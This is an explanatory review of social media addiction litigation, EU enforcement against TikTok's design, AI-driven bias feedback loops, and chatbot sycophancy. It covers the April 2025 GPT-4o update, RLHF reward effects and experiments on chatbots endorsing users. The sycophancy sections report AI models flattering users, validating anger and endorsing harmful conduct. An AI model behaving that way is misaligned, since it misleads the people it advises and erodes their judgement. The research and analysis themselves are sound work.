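Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over how the companies had built their platforms, and since 2024 plaintiffs have used similar arguments against chatbot makers. The trial judge accepted that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw.

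In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that nobody can separate design from content in this way. He imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. Masnick says nobody would get hooked on it, even with endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, so the harm must depend on what people post. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Techdirt quotes, calls the line between design and publishing "illusory", because social media services consist of other people's content and deciding how to present it is what publishers do.

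The paint example shows that these features have no effect without interesting content, but they might still have a large effect when the content is interesting. The way to test this is to compare the same videos with and without autoplay.

The objection has more force against holding companies liable for their recommendations. Autoplay works the same way whatever comes next, while a recommender selects the content, much as a newspaper editor does. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court said a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed trained purely on engagement may therefore have weaker protection than one that reflects a company's views on what is worth seeing.

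Masnick also worries about smaller sites. Search engines rank results, email services filter spam, and even a hobby forum has to put its posts in some order. If all of these are design choices, someone could blame any of them for a later harm. A plaintiff would still have to prove negligence and causation, which should defeat most weak claims, but a small site might not be able to afford a five-week trial even if it would win.

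### The appeal and the second trial

On 9 June 2026, the judge denied Meta and YouTube's request for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too (AP, 2026). Meta repeated its view that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is true of teenagers in general, but Kaley's claim required only that Instagram contributed substantially to the harm in her case.

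Her trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides judge what similar claims are worth. About 2,000 such claims from parents and school districts were pending at the time of the verdict. Jury selection began on 28 October 2026 in a second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers who blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled two days later, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether the companies were liable in the second case.

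The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about child predators and whether Meta had misled consumers about safety, so it is not evidence about compulsive use.

### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). European regulators can enforce these rules without showing that an app harmed a particular person. A company that did not foresee an effect can still break the rules by failing to look for it.

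In February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing in both duties (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought the screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender.

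TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, about feedback loops in TikTok's main "For You" feed. The more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, and the Commission considers this dangerous for minors and vulnerable adults. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They also said TikTok had identified some of the problems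 in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

Chan (2026) reported for AP, in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. The argument of Kleinberg and colleagues would support a similar change. It may be hard to carry out, because people watch hundreds of videos for every preference they state, and a like can be as impulsive as another minute of watching. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission says it does little to reduce how often harmful videos appear.

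TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission reaches a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. If its parent company ByteDance brought in the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

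## Biased AI judgements that make their users more biased

Some AI systems offer judgements, such as whether a scan looks abnormal or which applicants to interview. Developers often train them on earlier human judgements, which contain people's mistakes as well as their expertise. If those judgements are slightly biased, the software may exaggerate the bias, and people who consult it may then become more biased. Experiments published since 2024 support both effects, but nearly all took place in a single short session.

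### From slightly biased people to a more biased classifier

The main evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of twelve faces. Each group appeared for half a second, and participants said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, in which they answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time, and it shrank with practice.

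The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier labelled 65.33% of 300 new groups of faces "more sad", although only half of them were.

Another 50 people then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For 300 further groups, they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers also shifted, with "more sad" rising from 50.72% in the first block with the classifier to 61.44% in the last and averaging 56.3%. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that group, so they had learned its bias as well as deferring to it.

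Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment completed only one cycle. They did not train a second classifier on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show that the bias would keep growing.

### Why a classifier exaggerates a small imbalance

Suppose 100 groups of faces look practically identical, and people have labelled 53 of them sad and 47 happy. A classifier that always answers "sad" will match 53% of the labels. One that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only about 50% (0.53² + 0.47²). Training favours the more accurate strategy, so the classifier learns to answer "sad" every time, which turns a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 50.

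The exaggeration is smaller when some cases are clear. Imagine that 35 groups are obviously sad, 35 are obviously happy and 30 are too close to call, and that people label 18 of those 30 sad. People then answer "sad" 53 times in all. The classifier gives the majority answer for all 30 close cases, so it answers "sad" 65 times. The real answers were messier, but the totals in the experiment were close to these.

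Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing the labels. When they trained the classifier on correct labels but switched 3% of them to create a slight bias, its answers had the same 3-point bias. When they used random labels with a 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the same holds elsewhere, the exaggeration will be worst for the judgements people make least consistently.

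### Human partners and the AI label

The researchers also ran a version with people in place of the classifier. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time. This was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people saw their answers and did not become detectably more biased. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI:

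| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Average rise in "more sad" answers (points) | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Both the answers and the label mattered. Believing the answers came from an AI made people much more willing to change their minds, perhaps because they expected an AI to be better at the task. That expectation would have been reasonable, since the classifier judged 66% of the groups correctly, compared with 63% for the people who trained it.

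The comparison does not show that only AI can amplify a bias. Participants with a human partner saw one person's answer at a time, while the classifier had combined the answers of 50 people. Combining answers can itself exaggerate a bias. If 101 people each have a 53% chance of calling a group of faces sad, the majority will call it sad about 73% of the time.

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, found that people can amplify each other's biases without any AI. Their participants judged whether a display contained more green or more blue dots, and some earned a bonus for every dot of one colour. Those who judged alone chose the bonus colour 56.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who also saw the votes of eight earlier participants with the same incentive. The second group was also more accurate (64.6% compared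 with 60.8%), so following other people's votes can improve judgements while still passing on a bias.

### Accurate advice improves judgement

People can learn good judgement from software in the same way. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They worked with three programs: one was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 points, and one made large random errors. They again gave their own estimates before seeing the program's.

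With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, so they picked up about 8% of its bias. When 50 people in a follow-up used only the biased program, and for longer, their overestimate reached 5 points. Participants in the main experiment thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was equal, so they may have been less able to correct for the bias.

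### Stereotypes in images and first impressions

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs. Participants repeatedly saw six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty participants then looked at the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and did the task again. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. Among 50 others who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

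This is good evidence that the images caused the change, but participants saw 100 screens of financial managers and answered the same question straight afterwards. Someone who scrolls past one such picture in an advertisement would presumably be affected much less.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with gender stereotypes in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at strangers' faces and picked character traits that seemed to fit, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Even alone, they tended to pick stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Stereotyped recommendations strengthened this tendency, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Both effects also appeared when OpenAI's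 GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions to go with the faces.

In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations but only 29% of the bias in the contrary ones. The stereotyped advice therefore seemed more persuasive, but some or all of the gap may exist because participants already leaned towards the stereotypes. Even if both kinds of advice had shifted choices equally, the stereotyped advice would have produced the higher percentage.

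### Screening job applicants

The stakes are higher in hiring, where employers often use AI to recommend applicants and leave the decision to a person. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that person corrects a racially biased system. They analysed the choices of 528 people living in the United States, who had four minutes online to choose three of five male applicants for an interview. Two of the applicants were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic (depending on the participant's group), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

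The recommendations were simulated. In the "moderate" condition, their bias matched what the researchers had measured when three real language models ranked résumés. In the "severe" condition, the system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs such as computer systems analyst, participants chose more white than non-white applicants this often:

| Recommendations | White majority chosen |
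|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Moderately favour white applicants | 75.0% |
| Severely favour white applicants | 90.4% |
| Moderately favour non-white applicants | 25.0% |
| Severely favour non-white applicants | 9.3% |

These figures make the effect on applicants look larger than it was. Participants had to choose three people, so a white majority meant two white applicants and one non-white. The share of chosen applicants who were white rose from about 50% to about 63% under severe bias towards white applicants. That would still be a serious disadvantage for the other applicants.

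Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor made different choices when they saw them. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations tended to make less stereotyped choices, by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that requiring a person to take part in important decisions is not enough to protect applicants.

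The experiment supports that conclusion for closely matched applicants, where reviewers can follow the system without choosing a worse applicant and may use it to break a tie when unsure. It provides less evidence about cases where the system recommends someone plainly worse. It also does not show that participants became more biased, because they could see the recommendations as they chose and did no further screening without them. Participants working alone chose white and non-white applicants about equally, so there was no existing racial bias for the system to reinforce.

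### When the loop stays stable

A model's bias does not have to grow each time its developers retrain it. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model whose training data grow in rounds. Each round adds m examples that people have labelled and k that the current model has labelled, and the developers then retrain the model on everything. Suppose that no model's bias differs by more than δ from the bias in its own training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however many rounds follow, the model's bias will stay within this distance of the bias in the original human data:

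((m + k) / m) · δ

Let b be the extra bias that has built up in the training data, so that the model's extra bias is at most b + δ. The data stop getting more biased when each new batch is as biased as the existing data. Only the model's share of the batch adds extra bias, so at that point (k / (m + k)) · (b + δ) = b, which gives b = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the limit in the formula.

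If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when people label half of the new examples and 20 points when they label one in ten. If they label none, the formula gives no limit. Fresh human labels steady the model much as residents' crime reports steadied the simulated police patrols.

The other way to keep the loop stable is to make δ small. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in hospital uniform who could be either doctors or nurses, with 67% of the existing labels saying "nurse". The most accurate classifier will label every new photo "nurse". If there are as many new photos as old ones, the overall share of "nurse" labels will rise to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new photos "nurse" will keep the share at 67%, though it will make more mistakes. In their tests with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over the rounds, but much less when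 the model similarly sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable text.

The proof assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that δ does not grow as the data accumulate. It also assumes that people's labels never change, which the face experiment gives reason to doubt. If the people who supply the labels also use the model and adopt a fraction r of its extra bias, the same calculation gives a limit 1/(1 − r) times as high. By the last block of the face experiment, participants' rate of "more sad" answers had moved about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the classifier's rate. If r were three-quarters, the limit would be four times as high. This could matter for a hospital that trains its next model on the diagnoses of doctors who used the last one.

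### Whether the bias lasts

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts. The closest evidence comes from Vicente and Matute (2026), who switched the AI off partway through the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In their first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong.

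Students who had received no warning misclassified 29% of those samples with the AI's help and 19% after it was switched off. Working alone, they misclassified only 3% of the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells and which the AI had classified correctly. So the students kept making the AI's particular mistake without its advice, at least for a few minutes. The mistake did not clearly spread to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they classified in the AI's direction 54% of the time.

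Other students had read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They misclassified 13% of the problem samples with the AI and 7% without it. The difference between the groups after the AI was switched off was not statistically significant, so this experiment does not show that a warning prevents the lingering effect.

A stronger test would give people consistently biased advice and bring them back later. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, included a follow-up about two weeks later in which participants answered questions without AI. Unlike most participants in these studies, people at work would also have experience, colleagues and some responsibility for the result. They might resist bad advice better, or absorb more of it by using the same system every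 day for years.

There is a little evidence from real workplaces. Vicente and Matute cite a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. The case study suggests that the clinicians had unintentionally picked up the model's criteria. Even observational evidence is scarce for hiring. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the applicant study's senior author, says that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to obtain.

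## Chatbots that agree too much

The classifier in the face experiment had the same bias for everyone who used it. A chatbot can adapt to each user, so it may push two people in opposite directions. If a husband and wife each describe the same argument to it, it might tell each of them that the other was wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted "sycophancy".

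There is strong evidence that chatbots agree with people too much, and that training them on people's ratings can make this worse. The effect on people is less clear. In experiments on personal quarrels, an approving chatbot left people more certain that they were right than a disapproving one did. But in the broadest comparison with using no chatbot, AI advice moved people's decisions away from their first inclinations.

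### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

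OpenAI first said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

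OpenAI's automated tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the replies.

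OpenAI did not intend this effect, and its published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Other developers may have wanted some flattery from their models. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

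### How ratings become behaviour

The usual name for training on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A typical version has four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that can already hold a conversation.
2. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters repeat this for many prompts.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving every reply a score.
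4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The reward model usually turns scores into predicted choices with this formula, in which r is a reply's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time. If raters prefer reply A to reply B by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the formula fits if A's score is higher than B's by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

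The penalty in the last step stops the chatbot from abandoning everything it has learned in pursuit of a few high-scoring phrases. If w is the weight of the penalty, the training maximises

average score − w · (drift from the starting model)

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when each reply is as likely under the new model as under the old one, and grows as the models differ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem. The best possible model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/w), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

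Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip a friend's wedding. The starting model is equally likely to say that he was and to say that his friend has reason to be hurt. Raters prefer the agreeable reply by 60 to 40. After training, the odds of the agreeable reply are 1.5 to the power 1/w:

| Penalty weight (w) | Odds of the agreeable reply | How often the chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
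| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot's replies split in the same proportions as the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the 40% of raters who preferred candour have almost no influence. At that weight, even a 51–49 preference would become a 60–40 split. The classifier in the face experiment similarly exaggerated a small majority.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the agreeable reply. With a weight of 0.1, the same training would raise a rate of 1% to 37%, and a rate of 0.1% to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks.

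### When raters favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They prove that training makes the model agree more often if and only if agreeing replies get a larger multiplier e^(r/w), on average, than replies that correct the user. When the penalty is heavy and the model can hardly change, comparing average scores is enough. When the penalty is light, the highest-scoring replies largely determine the result.

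For example, suppose a model corrects the user half the time and otherwise picks one of ten agreeable replies. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer the correction 99% of the time. That one reply lowers the agreeable replies' average score below the correction's. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would eliminate the fawning reply and keep the other nine. The model would still end up agreeing 98% of the time, with subtler flattery that raters are less likely to spot.

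Raters might favour agreement because it sounds kinder, even if they do not share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets users rate replies to their own prompts.

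Checking whether raters agree with each other might not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that leads them to the same wrong judgments.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer or had objected to the right one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

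Training on preferences can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. In the same tests, a model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse than the public ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a reply's score when it agrees with a false belief. If the two replies about the wedding had concerned a matter of fact, subtracting 0.405 from the agreeable reply's score would have returned that reply to 50%. The researchers prove that a correction of this kind is the smallest change that keeps training from making the starting model more sycophantic. The correction requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by what it leaves out. It also requires knowing that the user is wrong, and for a quarrel between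 friends there may be no answer to look up.

Developers can also produce sycophancy without rewarding agreement directly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after they were trained to sound warmer. The researchers asked both versions the same questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, to separate deference to the user from lack of knowledge.

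### How often chatbots take the user's side

Much of what people discuss with chatbots goes beyond factual questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, including cases where the user had behaved badly. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

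| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for general advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The study's best-known finding is that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues label each model's result with its difference from the human rate, including for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero and a percentage increase would be impossible to calculate. The Decoder also reads the chart for general advice as showing models 38 to 55 points above people. People's rate for general advice was 39%, so the models were more than twice as likely as people to endorse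 the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the finding to mean that a chatbot was 49 per cent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view, which would put the models' rate for general advice at about 58%.

That figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. According to a 2025 preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers excluded neutral replies and ones that approved only by implication, because human judges could not reliably tell these apart. For general advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on 885 of the 3,027 prompts, or 29%. When the researchers instead counted explicit endorsements as a share of all prompts, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did, while the other nine still endorsed them more often.

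The result for the Reddit posts is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to say whether the writer was in the wrong, and a model answering at random would have sided with half the writers. The average of 51% shows that models often disagreed with Reddit, but it is less clear evidence that they favoured the user. The rate also varied widely between models, from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen. In one case, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

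### An approving chatbot in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

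In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past, such as leaving someone out of an event. They exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval:

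| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these percentages correspond to 1.04 and 0.49 points on scales from 1 to 7. The effect on conviction is substantial for a single conversation, while the effect on willingness to make amends is fairly small. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

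Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating. People did, however, trust a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it. In the face experiment, by contrast, the AI label made people much more willing to change their answers. One possible explanation for the effect is that approving replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

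The experiments had neither a neutral-advice group nor a no-chatbot group, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is reinforcement. Suppose participants would have rated themselves 4.7 out of 7 without any advice. If approval raised this to 5.2 and disapproval lowered it to 4.2, approval would have caused only half of the one-point gap. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral chatbot is difficult to build because people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group with no chatbot would still have helped.

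The approving chatbot was realistic. When the researchers had ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, both endorsed users about as often as the approving chatbot did, which made the disapproving chatbot the unusual one.

It is also uncertain whether the people in the live chat became more mistaken. Reddit users had given verdicts on the imagined disputes, but for the real ones the researchers chose ambiguous situations in which either side might have had a good case. Someone who feels guilty about a reasonable decision may be right to feel better after talking it over.

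The researchers also did not check what participants did afterwards. A person who rates herself less willing to apologise after a chat may still apologise later. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid causing distress, so the results cannot be extended to delusions or suicidal thoughts, which have led to lawsuits against chatbot makers. All the participants were in the United States. The researchers tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and even GPT-5, one of the newest of them, is now well behind the leading systems.

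### The argument over human comparisons

In July 2026 Science published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted the main result and described sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". But Meng questioned the human comparison, because highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they are "also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and have fewer users.

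Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that people often expect the same system to play several. They had used strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. Their findings also held when paid online workers replaced Reddit users. They left open whether friends and relatives would differ from the chatbots more or less than strangers did.

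The reply is persuasive on the narrower question of whether chatbots are as impartial as they seem. But Meng's objection is relevant to how much difference a chatbot makes to the person asking. A woman who would otherwise have complained to her best friend may get the same loyal answer from either. If she would otherwise have asked a colleague who knew both sides, the chatbot could make her much more stubborn.

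### Advice that brings people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI, or a chat with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic.

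In the sharing task, suppose that people who lean towards generosity give $5 on average without advice, and those who lean towards keeping the money give $1. AI advice that strengthened both leanings would widen this $4 gap. Across the 30 tasks, the ordinary AI narrowed such gaps by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the advice would push people further apart.

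The AI also told people things they had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, it made their answers slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users who expect flattery allow for it, so they learn more from the AI's disagreement than from its agreement. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

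The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gaps less, but it did not widen them compared with no chat. In both studies, the more agreeable chatbot left people closer to where they had started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none.

The answer may well depend on the subject. An AI can have more information than its user about investing, but about a quarrel it has only what the user chose to tell it, so it has fewer facts with which to correct them. People may also be worse at allowing for flattery when they are the subject. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the approving chatbot as unbiased about as often (7%) as the disapproving one (8%).

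PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann write that in these experiments, standard models had no effect on people's attitudes on four highly polarised political issues, but models designed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

### Whether users want still more agreement

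A feedback loop would form only if users rewarded agreement as well as responding to it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and in the live chat, those who used the approving chatbot were 13% more inclined to use it again than those who used the disapproving one. But each participant had tried only one kind, and the disapproving replies were an unattractive alternative because they told people that their conduct was morally unacceptable.

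*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a fairer test. Five hundred people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called their choice the most objective. A company that trained a model on these choices would reward it for making users feel understood, though nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two AIs.

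Users do not necessarily want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people like. The public backlash against the GPT-4o update partly supports this, but users in OpenAI's earlier A/B test had seemed to like the update. People may enjoy flattery in individual replies but object once they notice the pattern.

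Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that companies were making their models more sycophantic. They sent 60 standard opening messages, two for each of their 30 tasks (one per leaning), to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary AI in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so a newer model could do well on it and still take the user's side later in a conversation about a family conflict.

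## Chatbots and delusional beliefs

Chatbots that agree too much may reinforce delusions as well as grievances. Reports since 2025 describe people who came away from weeks of conversation with a chatbot convinced that they had made a historic discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Their chat logs show chatbots repeatedly endorsing these beliefs. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions, deepened ones already forming, or merely supplied the subject for delusions that would have occurred anyway.

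A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition in which people may also hear or see things that are not there, or have disorganised thoughts.

### How the conversations develop

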